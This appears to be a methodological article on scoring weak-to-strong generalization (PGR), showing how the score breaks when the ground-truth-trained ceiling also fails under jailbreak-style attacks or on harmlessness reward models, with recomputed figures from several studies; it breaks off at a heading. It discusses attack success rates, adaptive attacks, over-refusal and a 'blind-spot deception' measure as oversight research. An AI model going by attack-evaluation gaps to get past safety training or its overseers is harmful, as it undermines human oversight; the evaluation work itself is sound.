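# Scoring recovered safety performance when the ground-truth-trained ceiling also fails under attack

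## What a recovered-performance score measures and what it assumes

Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies what a capable AI model learns when its only teacher is a less capable one. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of the same strong model trained on correct answers that the student closes. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the experiment and the score together in December 2023. PGR is easy to interpret on ordinary tasks, where the strong model trained on correct answers does far better than the weak one. It is harder to interpret for resistance to attack, because the model trained on correct answers often fails there too, and the gap in the denominator can shrink to a point or two.

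### The three models and the formula

Developers steer today's models largely by training them on people's labels or ratings of outputs. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the first paper, describes a future model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code, more than experts could reliably check. Humans would be "weak supervisors" of such a model. Because superhuman models did not exist in 2023, OpenAI proposed an experiment in which a small model, standing in for the human, supervises a large model, standing in for the superhuman one.

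*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses three models. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that is fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) with true labels. It then labels examples it was not trained on, and gets some of them wrong. The student is a large pretrained model fine-tuned only on those labels. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on true labels. The hope is that the large model learned enough about the task in pretraining for mediocre labels to bring out that ability. The risk is that the student learns to imitate its supervisor, including the mistakes.

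PGR puts the three test results into one number:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The numerator is the raw gain, in points, and the denominator is the reference gap. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The raw gain is 12 points, the reference gap is 20, and PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0. Burns and colleagues came close to this case by writing the weak supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, compared with roughly 0.2 on the original tasks.

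Dividing by the reference gap makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but it discards the size of the gain. In an image-recognition experiment from the same paper, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. Another, built on a stronger model, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The second student is the better classifier and has nearly twice the raw gain, but its score is lower. PGR works as a measure of how much of a strong model's ability the weak labels brought out, but it misleads readers who take a higher PGR to mean a better model, as they naturally would when the score is for a safety property.

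### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions and summarized by the median across datasets. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of several answers people prefer. Developers use such reward models to train chatbots.

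On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On chess, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Reward modeling, the closest of these tasks to safety training, had the worst results, with PGR usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

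The best-known figure comes from adding what the paper calls an auxiliary confidence loss. This trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, so that a confident student can depart from the weak label. For the largest students, the weight on the student's own answer rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

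These results and the models tested date from 2023, but the procedure is still in use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and the same formula as the standard pipeline. The general finding has also held up. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) states that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap to strong supervision.

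### What has to be true for the fraction to mean anything

The ceiling has to be clearly better than the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues wrote that the student will "typically" land between the two, and *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes PGR as "usually" between 0 and 1, but this is not guaranteed. On some of the original 22 datasets, larger models did worse than smaller ones even with true labels (inverse scaling), which would put the ceiling below the supervisor for some pairs of models. Taking the median across tasks keeps a few such cases from dominating the summary, but it doesn't help a study with only one task.

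Guo and Yang (2024) ran into the problem on ordinary benchmarks in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, using pairs of open models of fairly similar size. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on a test of commonsense inference, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in such cases and print a dash. On school mathematics, the same pair had a positive reference gap of one point, with the supervisor at 11.6% and the ceiling at 12.6%. The student scored 9.2%, and its loss of 2.4 points became a PGR of −2.43. In the same table, a student that lost 11.8 points on an ethics test, about five times as much, has a milder PGR of −2.25 because its reference gap was about five points. Voiding PGR when the gap is slightly negative but printing it when the gap is slightly positive also seems a bit arbitrary, since a gap of one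 point is a poor divisor in either case.

The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling can vanish because every model succeeds. A team at EleutherAI, an open research group, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student on 25 datasets, and set four aside because all three models were nearly perfect on them. Under attack, the gap tends to vanish because all three models do badly. Training on true labels also doesn't guarantee a strong ceiling. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a mathematical setting in which a large model without pretraining learns essentially nothing from true labels and performs worse than the weak supervisor. Chatbots are pretrained, but the result still shows that a ceiling depends on how much the model learns from its labels as well as on the quality of those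 labels.

The score also assumes that the ceiling represents what the strong model can do. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". In practice it is the result of one training recipe, and the score depends on which recipe is chosen. When they gave their reward-model students an extra round of training on conversation text, the same step also improved models trained on true labels, so they retrained the ceiling to match. Had they kept the old ceiling, part of the apparent recovery would have come from the extra training rather than from better use of weak labels.

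There is evidence that the usual ceiling is too low. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets, and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They suggest this is because a weak supervisor has some knowledge the student lacks. If a training method could use the knowledge of both models well, the attainable level would be higher than earlier estimates suggested. In theoretical work on a class of simple linear learners, Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student can beat its supervisor without matching a student trained on clean labels, and vice versa. They also show that errors in weak labels can partly cancel a bias in the learning method, so clean labels do not always give the best result. In *When In-Distribution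 Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, students trained with one method finished on average 0.11 points above their ceiling.

A PGR over 100% is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The student may really have surpassed the reference model, or the reference gap may have been so small that a trivial difference became a large ratio. Readers can usually tell which from the three raw scores, but not from the PGR alone.

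Finally, all three models have to be scored on the same test with the same metric. The direction of the scale does not matter. *Discrepancies are Virtue* writes PGR in terms of error, where lower is better, but this only changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator. More generally, if every score s becomes a + b·s, the a cancels in the subtractions and the b in the division. Other changes of scale do alter the result. The EleutherAI team measured how well its models ranked correct answers above incorrect ones (ROC AUC), while Burns and colleagues measured the share of correct answers on their language tasks, so a PGR of 0.5 does not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

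### From accuracy to resistance

The 2023 experiments measured performance on ordinary held-out examples, with nobody trying to make the models fail. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and listed robustness to "optimization pressure" among the problems for future work. For example, they asked whether a reward model with a high PGR would still give sensible ratings once another model had trained hard to score well on it. In an appendix, they say their wider plan assumes that the concepts drawn out of a strong model are robust enough or do not need to be. An attacker applies the same kind of pressure from outside, by searching for inputs on which the model goes wrong. Using PGR to measure attack resistance therefore applies the score in a setting that Burns and colleagues explicitly left to future work.

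*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attacks. It also points to a theoretical result that explains why a ceiling can fail. If a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack, even if the training labels are true. A ceiling may handle nearly every plainly worded harmful request correctly and still fail against an attacker who keeps searching for a prompt that works.

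Measuring that failure takes some vocabulary of its own.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer; lower is better | An attacker tries 100 harmful requests and gets a harmful answer to 30 of them: ASR is 30% |
| Attack budget | How many attempts, or how much computation, the attacker may spend on each request | The attacker may try each request 200 times |
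| Adaptive attack | An attack adjusted to the particular model or defence under test | The attacker watches how a filter responds and revises the next attempt to suit |
| Benign look-alike prompt | A harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic | "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" |
| Over-refusal rate | The share of benign look-alike prompts that a model refuses; lower is better | A model refuses 30 of 200 such prompts: the rate is 15% |

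The over-refusal rate is there because ASR is easy to game. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and no use.

An ASR is hard to interpret without the attack budget, since a model that withstands one attempt may fail on the two-hundredth. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, states a budget of 200 full attempts per test case. It also reports results for fixed and adaptive attacks separately, on the grounds that testing against a fixed set can substantially overestimate robustness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) recounts that defences that looked robust against a fixed set have repeatedly broken once the attacker optimized against the system actually in use.

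Adaptive attacks make it harder to give every model the same test, because an attacker who adjusts to each model will send different prompts to the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Evaluators can still hold constant the list of harmful requests, the attack budget, the method of adjustment and the standard for judging an answer harmful. If the ceiling faces an attack tuned to it while the student faces a generic one, the difference between their scores is partly due to the difference in attacks.

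Now suppose an experimenter gets all of this right. In this invented example, three models face the same 100 harmful requests, with the same budget and an equally well-adapted attack. The attacker succeeds on 92 requests against the weak supervisor, 90 against the student and 91 against the ceiling.

PGR = (90 − 92) / (91 − 92) = (−2) / (−1) = 2

The student has recovered 200% of the gap, but it still gives harmful answers to about nine requests in ten, as do the other two models. It gained only two points, while the student in the earlier accuracy example gained 12 and scored 60%. For the same student, the score would have been undefined if the ceiling's ASR had been 92%, and −200% if it had been 93%. With 100 requests, the standard error of an ASR near 91% is about three points, so a rerun with new requests could easily produce any of these ceilings.

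## A 2024 safety and toxicity pilot: scores that run the wrong way and baselines that move

In October 2024, three researchers at the University of Tulsa posted an early attempt to apply PGR to safety. In the workshop version, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) trained small language models to spot unsafe prompts, continue a text without turning toxic, and answer questions about privacy policies. The gaps between their weak supervisors and their ceilings are wide enough that no ratio becomes extremely large, but their results illustrate two simpler problems that can arise in any study: a measure on which lower numbers are better, and a baseline that changes along with the method.

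### A safety score without an attacker

On the safety task, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, both OpenAI models from 2019. Ye and colleagues took 6,421 unsafe prompts from AdvBench and S-Eval, two public collections of harmful requests, and added 5,047 safe prompts written by ChatGPT. The safety score is a model's accuracy at telling the two kinds apart. The weak supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863. If the test prompts had the same mix as the whole dataset, a model that called every prompt unsafe would score 0.56.

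The score is weak evidence of attack resistance because no attacker in this experiment reads a model's answers and revises a prompt until it gets through. It is also weak evidence about over-refusal, since the safe prompts don't resemble harmful requests. One of them is "Discuss the role of humor in coping with life's challenges".

An example from the appendix shows that a model can fail to recognize an unsafe prompt and still give no harmful help. Asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the ceiling model refused. The weak supervisor answered with a sentence about being grateful to its parents, and the student with one about having fought for everything itself. Ye and colleagues count both answers as failures to identify an unsafe prompt, but an evaluator measuring ASR would count both as failed attacks, since neither helps anyone build the site. A very weak model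 can have a low ASR because it can't give a useful answer to anything.

### The toxicity result, recomputed

For toxicity, Ye and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. They fine-tuned models on text with low toxicity and had them continue the openings. Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated each continuation from 0 to 1. A model's score is its average rating, and lower is better. They used GPT-1 as well as GPT-2 because earlier researchers had found that a model's size makes little difference to its toxicity. This could be a problem for PGR, since a property that barely changes with size may leave only a small reference gap.

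The weak supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. The standard formula gives:

PGR = (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = (−0.037) / (−0.059) = 0.627

Ye and colleagues print 0.373. Rounding can't account for the difference, because any unrounded averages consistent with the published ones would put PGR between 0.61 and 0.65. The printed number is the share of the gap that remains after training:

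(0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200) = 0.022 / 0.059 = 0.373

It is easy to see how someone could arrive at this. With accuracy, the weak supervisor normally has the lowest of the three numbers and the ceiling the highest. Anyone who sorts the toxicity scores by the same habit puts 0.200 where the weak supervisor belongs and 0.259 where the ceiling belongs. Every subtraction then comes out positive and the result lies between 0 and 1, so nothing looks wrong. Whether this is what happened in the pilot is a guess, but exchanging the two reference models always has the same effect. Writing W for the weak supervisor's score, S for the student's and C for the ceiling's:

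(S − C) / (W − C) = 1 − (S − W) / (C − W) = 1 − PGR

The other entries in the column follow the standard formula, which gives the weak supervisor 0.000 and the ceiling 1.000. On the scale that gives the student 0.373, the supervisor would score 1.000 and the ceiling 0.000. The 0.373 is unchanged in the March 2025 revision.

The error understates the researchers' own result, since their student recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap rather than a little over a third. It would matter more in a comparison of methods, because it reverses the ranking. A better student with an average toxicity of 0.205 would have a true PGR of 0.92 but a swapped score of 0.08. Readers can catch the error without any division, because a student that lies between its two reference models and closer to the ceiling must have a PGR above one half.

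Another mistake is to convert only some of the scores. If only the student's toxicity score were converted, to a non-toxicity score of 0.778, PGR would be about −8.8. On this task, a reader would notice the error at once. Under attack, the reference gap may be a point or less, so −8.8 could be correct, and an implausible value no longer reliably indicates an error.

### Which changes of scale leave PGR alone

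Researchers can compute PGR from toxicity or ASR without first converting them to higher-is-better scores. Replacing every score s with a + b·s (with b not zero) leaves PGR unchanged, because a and b cancel. Turning ASR into 1 − ASR is the case a = 1, b = −1, and turning fractions into percentages is the case a = 0, b = 100. The toxicity scores convert to 0.741, 0.778 and 0.800, which give a PGR of 0.037 / 0.059 = 0.627, the same as before the conversion. The cancellation requires the same a and b for all three models, a condition that the −8.8 calculation violates.

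Percentage improvements, which safety papers often report, depend on whether the score measures toxicity or non-toxicity. The same change of 0.037 is a 14% cut in toxicity relative to the student's supervisor (0.037 / 0.259) but only a 5% rise in non-toxicity (0.037 / 0.741). PGR has an advantage here, as does the raw gain, which only changes sign when the score is reversed.

A nonlinear rescaling does change PGR. Taking logarithms of the toxicity scores gives ln(0.222 / 0.259) / ln(0.200 / 0.259), or 0.596. Taking logarithms of the non-toxicity scores gives 0.636, so the logarithmic result also depends on which of the two is scored. The effect is modest because the three scores are close together. With invented ASRs of 80% for the weak supervisor, 40% for the student and 1% for the ceiling, ordinary PGR is 0.51 and the logarithmic version is 0.16. The student has removed about half of the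 percentage-point gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, but it has halved the attacker's success rate only once, and matching the ceiling would take more than five further halvings. Someone who cares about the number of harmful answers would use the ordinary scale, while someone who wants attacks to be very rare might prefer the logarithmic one, which can't be used if the ceiling's ASR is zero. Giving the attacker more attempts also rescales ASR nonlinearly, which is one reason PGR depends on the attack budget.

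Cut-offs are a common and less visible source of the same trouble. Ye and colleagues report average toxicity, but they also call a continuation toxic when it scores 0.5 or more, and a study could just as well report the share of toxic continuations. Their appendix gives the scores for two openings:

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | 0.505 | 0.455 | 0.014 | |
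| Second opening | 0.493 | 0.304 | 0.082 | |
| Average toxicity | 0.499 | 0.380 | 0.048 | 0.26 |
| Share scoring 0.5 or more | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The two examples show that the same six continuations can yield a PGR of 0.26 or a perfect 1, depending on whether the evaluator averages the ratings or counts those above a threshold. The count treats the student and the ceiling alike, even though the student crossed the threshold by a small margin and the ceiling by a large one. ASR is also a count of this kind, since it depends on where a judge draws the line between harmful and harmless answers. Because the two examples were hand-picked, they are not evidence about the models.

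### When better supervisors lower the score

Ye and colleagues also tried to improve the labels in the safety task. They drew several random samples of the training data, trained a weak supervisor on each, and combined the supervisors' predictions by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The first two rows below are their results. The third row uses the original single supervisor as the baseline for the new student.

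| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |
| Voting, old baseline | 0.725 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.210 |

With voting, the student improved and its PGR fell, because the baseline improved as well. Rearranging the formula shows how much the student would have needed to gain:

S = (1 − PGR) × W + PGR × C

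With a fixed ceiling and a PGR of 0.181, the student must gain 0.82 points for each point the supervisor gains to keep the same PGR. Voting raised the supervisor's score by 0.6 points, so the student needed to gain about 0.5 points, but it gained 0.4.

The 0.174 measures how far the student got beyond the labels it received towards the ceiling, which is the right measure for research into why strong models outperform their teachers. The 0.210 measures how much of the original gap voting and training close together. A developer choosing between one supervisor and several would want this second number, or just the two student accuracies. The fall from 0.181 to 0.174 does not show whether voting helped, because the two scores measure progress from different starting points.

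The choice of baseline can change PGR a great deal. Suppose a better voting scheme brought both the supervisors and the student to 0.800. PGR would be zero with the new baseline, although this student is far better than either of the real ones, and 0.54 with the old baseline. But the old baseline can also make PGR too high, because the supervisors' improvement is counted as the student's. A student that copied the voted labels and scored 0.731 would still get a PGR of 0.04.

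These differences in the pilot are probably all too small to interpret. Ye and colleagues write that voting "significantly improved" performance, but they give no error bars. Even if they had tested on all 11,468 of their prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% would be about 0.4 points, as large as the student's gain. Testing both students on the same prompts would cancel some of that noise. The fall in PGR could also be due to rounding, because unrounded accuracies consistent with the published ones could make it rise from 0.174 to 0.180.

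In other studies with several supervisors, the supervisors have improved more than the student. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose sampling method the pilot borrows, tried boosting in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. Boosting trains supervisors one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It slightly raised the supervisors' accuracy, but the students gained nothing and in some cases got worse. When the student is below the ceiling and doesn't improve, a better supervisor always lowers the PGR.

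*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports separate gains of up to 4% for the combined supervisors and up to 3.2% for the student on familiar kinds of data. Reporting the gains separately is the clearest way to present such results, since readers can see which model improved.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average accuracy of the individual supervisors as the baseline. Voting can't move this baseline, because it combines the supervisors' verdicts without changing the supervisors, but training different supervisors can. On one of the paper's image datasets, a student taught by the paper's own method reached 29.5% accuracy with a PGR of 10%, while a student taught by a rival method had lower accuracy, 28.7%, but a higher PGR, 13%. The rival's PGR implies a baseline of about 24%, compared with roughly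 26% for the standard supervisors, probably because the rival method trains each supervisor on only part of the data, which makes the average supervisor weaker.

### What later safety studies measured

The pilot's combination of prompt recognition and average toxicity did not become a standard. Preference data was already a common alternative. *Super(ficial)-alignment* had compared harmlessness reward models by accuracy in June 2024, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports raw gains on unfamiliar datasets alongside PGR. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) covers fairness, privacy and robustness to adversarial inputs.

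Jeon and colleagues also tested the models' own answers for harmlessness. The supervisors had learned from helpfulness comparisons and then had to judge harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the weak supervisor's answers won 59.8% of comparisons, the best student's 64.0% and the ceiling's 67.0%, for a PGR of 59%. A higher win rate is better, and the reported PGR is consistent with the raw numbers.

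Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, do not use a ceiling. On two sets of preference data, they measure the share of the student's errors that are confident errors on examples where the weak supervisor was unsure. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the student's confidence in the right answer must be below 0.4 and the supervisor's between 0.4 and 0.6. They call this share "blind-spot deception", although it requires no intent to deceive. Across four training procedures, it was most strongly associated with how widely the student's confidence varied. A lower share is better, but its denominator, the student's total errors, also moves. If a student cuts its errors from 100 to 40 and its blind-spot errors from 20 to 12, the share rises from 20% to 30%.

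In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a higher safety score again means more unsafe answers. Saha and colleagues first removed the existing safety training from models of one to two billion parameters by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 harmful questions and answers. They then trained the models on ratings from automated evaluators, using prompts adapted to each model's current weaknesses. Safety on attack prompts improved by 41% compared with the deliberately lowered baseline. They also trained the same models on a much larger set of human-labelled preferences, the nearest equivalent to a ceiling in this design. The models trained on automated ratings were 17% safer on attack prompts than these human-supervised ones, so a PGR that used the human-supervised models as its ceiling would be above 1.

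## Harmlessness reward models: gaps near zero, at zero and reversed

The reference gaps in the Tulsa pilot were wide enough to keep PGR between 0 and 1. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a May 2026 study of reward models by Khoi Le and colleagues, reports reference gaps of 0.08 points, exactly zero and −1.03 points. The first gives a PGR of 4,200%, the second leaves PGR undefined, and the third gives +253% for a student that did worse than its supervisor. The paper also gives the raw accuracies, so readers can work out what happened in each case.

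### Six datasets, two model families, four training methods

Le and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of responses where the dataset marks one as better. A model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it rates the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50%. Three of the datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). "True labels" means the dataset's own labels, which come from people in Anthropic's data and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

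The researchers split each dataset's training pairs in half, one half for the weak supervisor and the other for the student. In the Llama family, a 1-billion-parameter model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one; in the Qwen family, the sizes were 1.7 and 8 billion. The researchers then tested each model on its own dataset's test set and, with no further training, on those of the other two datasets in its category. This gave 36 combinations of model family, training set and test set.

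The students learned in four ways. Naive training fits the weak labels. Confidence-based training adds the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 experiments. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes out reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model then picks the label. ANCHOR, the paper's own method, penalizes the student when its internal representations drift away from those of the pretrained model. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

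This study tests distribution shift, not attack. A Qwen model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on RAIL is given prompts and responses in another style, labelled under another policy, but nobody searches for pairs that it will misjudge. The accuracies therefore provide little evidence about ASR. The arithmetic is the same, though, and the study is useful for examining it because the gaps vary so much. The 18 Llama gaps range from 1.6 to 9.6 points. Eight of the 18 Qwen gaps are below one point, probably because the small Qwen model is already close to the large one at this kind of judgement.

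Le and colleagues report PGR only for tests on the training dataset, which gives 48 scores. Only 12 are in the usual range of 0 to 100%, while 18 are above 100% and 18 are negative. The researchers include PGR for comparability with earlier work and warn that it can become extreme when the gap is small. The PGRs below for unfamiliar datasets are recomputed from their accuracies.

### A gap of one test pair

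On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen weak supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. All four students beat both. Naive training reached 88.79%, confidence-based training 89.20%, ANCHOR 90.18% and SEAM 91.33%. For SEAM:

PGR = (91.33 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 3.36 / 0.08 = 42, or 4,200%

The test has 1,222 pairs, so each pair is worth 0.08 points. The supervisor judged 1,075 pairs correctly, the ceiling 1,076 and the SEAM student 1,116. PGR is therefore 41 divided by 1, or 4,100% (the other 100% is rounding). It would have been 2,050% if the ceiling had judged one more pair correctly, undefined with one fewer, and −4,100% with two fewer.

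A gain of 3.36 points is decent but not extraordinary. On the same dataset, the Llama student trained with SEAM gained 7.94 points, more than twice as much. Its PGR is 236% because its reference gap was 3.36 points.

The ceiling was close to the weak supervisor even though the models could score much higher on this test. The large Qwen model trained on RAIL's true labels scored 95.34% on PKU-SafeRLHF, seven points above the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels, although RAIL has less than a third as much training data. Even the small Qwen model trained on RAIL reached 91.24%. The PKU-trained model is therefore not a true upper bound. If the RAIL-trained large model replaced it as the ceiling, the reference gap would be 7.37 points and, with the same students, SEAM's 4,200% would become a much more believable 46%, compared with 11% for naive training.

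### Confidence intervals for a ratio

The gap of 0.08 points is also far smaller than its own uncertainty. Across seeds, the weak supervisor's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.48 points and the ceiling's 0.42. If each accuracy is the mean of three runs, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.48²/3 + 0.42²/3) = 0.37 points

The gap is about a fifth of a standard error from zero, so its true value could easily be negative. That standard error covers only randomness in training, and the choice of test pairs adds further uncertainty. If the two models disagree on one pair in ten, for example, the choice of 1,222 test pairs adds a standard error of about 0.9 points.

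Dividing by such a number needs its own statistics. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide written for psychologists, explains the standard solution, which the statistician E. C. Fieller developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Take any candidate value r for the true PGR. If r is right, then the gain minus r times the gap is zero on average. This quantity is a difference, which behaves much better than a ratio, so we can check whether it is further from zero than chance would allow:

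T = (gain − r × gap) / √(V_gain − 2r × K + r² × V_gap)

V_gain and V_gap are the squared standard errors of the gain and the gap. K is the covariance of the gain and the gap, which isn't zero because both subtract the same weak supervisor's score. The 95% confidence set contains every r for which T lies between about −1.96 and 1.96.

The form of the set depends on the gap, which is the denominator. If the gap is clearly different from zero, the set is an ordinary interval. Otherwise, the set has no upper or lower limit, and it excludes either a range of values in the middle or nothing at all. The table shows the method applied to four of the Le results, using the variation between seeds.

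| Student | Gain | Reference gap (standard error) | PGR | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR | 3.57 | 5.31 (0.49) | 67% | 55% to 78% |
| Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, naive | 4.91 | 3.36 (0.58) | 146% | 108% to 211% |
| Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, SEAM | 3.36 | 0.08 (0.37) | 4,200% | below −441% or above 451% |
| Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, naive | 0.82 | 0.08 (0.37) | 1,025% | below −19% or above 108% |

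The set for SEAM looks strange but makes sense on a graph. With the gap on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis, PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to the result. SEAM's result lies well above the origin and almost on the vertical axis, so the slope becomes steeply positive if the result moves slightly to the right and steeply negative if it moves slightly to the left. The data show that SEAM's gain was several times larger than the gap, but not whether the gap was positive.

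A symmetric interval around the estimate would hide this. The common shortcut, which Franz calls the Taylor method, gives SEAM a range from about −33,000% to 42,000%. That range includes 50%, which would mean the gain was half the size of the gap, and the data clearly rule that out. According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), any method that can't produce unbounded limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Franz considers the simpler methods safe when the denominator is at least three standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.37, that would require a gap of at least 1.1 points.

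The sets in the table are probably too narrow, because three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation and the calculation ignores the choice of test pairs. Le and colleagues describe the accuracies as means over three seeds, but all 36 printed for the PKU-SafeRLHF test correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 1,222. A mean of three runs would do that only about a third of the time. If the printed figures are from single runs, the standard error of the gap is 0.64 points, and the set for naive training excludes no value.

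Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with the "proportion of treatment effect explained", which measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome such as survival is captured by an earlier marker such as a blood test. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* points out that the proportion is undefined when its denominator, the total treatment effect, is zero. The proportion can also exceed one, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* warns that its confidence intervals are wide unless the treatment effect is larger than four standard errors.

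Health economists also use a ratio of two differences, dividing a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends plotting the two differences on a plane rather than relying only on the interval for their ratio. PGR could be handled the same way by plotting gain against gap, where SEAM's result would be an unremarkable point near the vertical axis.

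### When the gap is zero or negative

PGR is undefined for the Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on RAIL, because the weak supervisor and the ceiling both scored 81.50% (793 of 973 pairs) and the gap between them is zero. Naive training gained 1.85 points over that score, and SEAM lost 2.67. ANCHOR gained 0.93 points according to the paper's table of accuracies, but 1.85 according to its summary table. The two tables also disagree on a few other ANCHOR entries.

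A reversed gap is worse, because the formula still returns a number. When the Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 took the Anthropic Helpful test, the weak supervisor scored 59.43% and the ceiling 58.40%. The ANCHOR student fell to 56.82%:

PGR = (56.82 − 59.43) / (58.40 − 59.43) = (−2.61) / (−1.03) = 2.53, or +253%

The SEAM student rose to 67.63%, better than either reference model by a wide margin:

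PGR = (67.63 − 59.43) / (58.40 − 59.43) = 8.20 / (−1.03) = −7.96, or −796%

Confidence-based training has an accuracy of 57.85% and a PGR of +153%, while naive training has an accuracy of 59.39% and a PGR of +4%. The order of the four students by PGR is the reverse of their order by accuracy. This always happens when the gap is negative, because the students' PGRs all have the same negative denominator.

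The sign of PGR therefore doesn't show whether a student improved. Readers need the sign of the gap too:

| Reference gap | Student against supervisor | PGR | What happened | Example (supervisor, student, ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Better | Positive | The student improved; above 100%, it also beat the ceiling | 74.03, 75.74, 79.34: +32% |
| Positive | Worse | Negative | The student fell below both reference models | 75.74, 72.68, 79.23: −88% |
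| Zero | Better or worse | Undefined | The gain is the only information | 81.50, 83.35, 81.50: no score |
| Negative | Better | Negative | The student beat both reference models | 59.43, 67.63, 58.40: −796% |
| Negative | Worse | Positive | The student got worse; above 100%, it also fell below the ceiling | 59.43, 56.82, 58.40: +253% |

A negative score means that the student did either worse than both reference models or better than both. Taking the absolute value of the denominator would rank the students correctly again, but the size of the score would still mean nothing, because matching the ceiling is no longer an achievement.

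Guo and Yang avoided this problem by printing dashes instead of PGRs where the gap was reversed. On their commonsense test, the ceiling was 0.3 points below the supervisor. Their best student reached 90.0% and beat both, but its PGR would have been −200%. Plain training on weak labels produced a student 2.8 points below the supervisor, and its PGR would have been +933%. On the ethics test, a student that scored 66.9%, compared with its supervisor's 89.4%, would have had a PGR of +776%. Omitting these values was clearly right, although a reader who looks only at the PGR column will miss that one of the dashes belongs to the best student.

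The reversal in the Qwen models may not be real. The gap of −1.03 points is 2.3 standard errors from zero if only the seeds vary, which is borderline with three runs, and the choice of 2,332 test pairs adds more uncertainty. SEAM's gain of 8.2 points has the worst score in this group, but it is the only solid result, because it is far too large to come from the choice of seeds or test pairs.

### Scores above 100% with a sizeable gap

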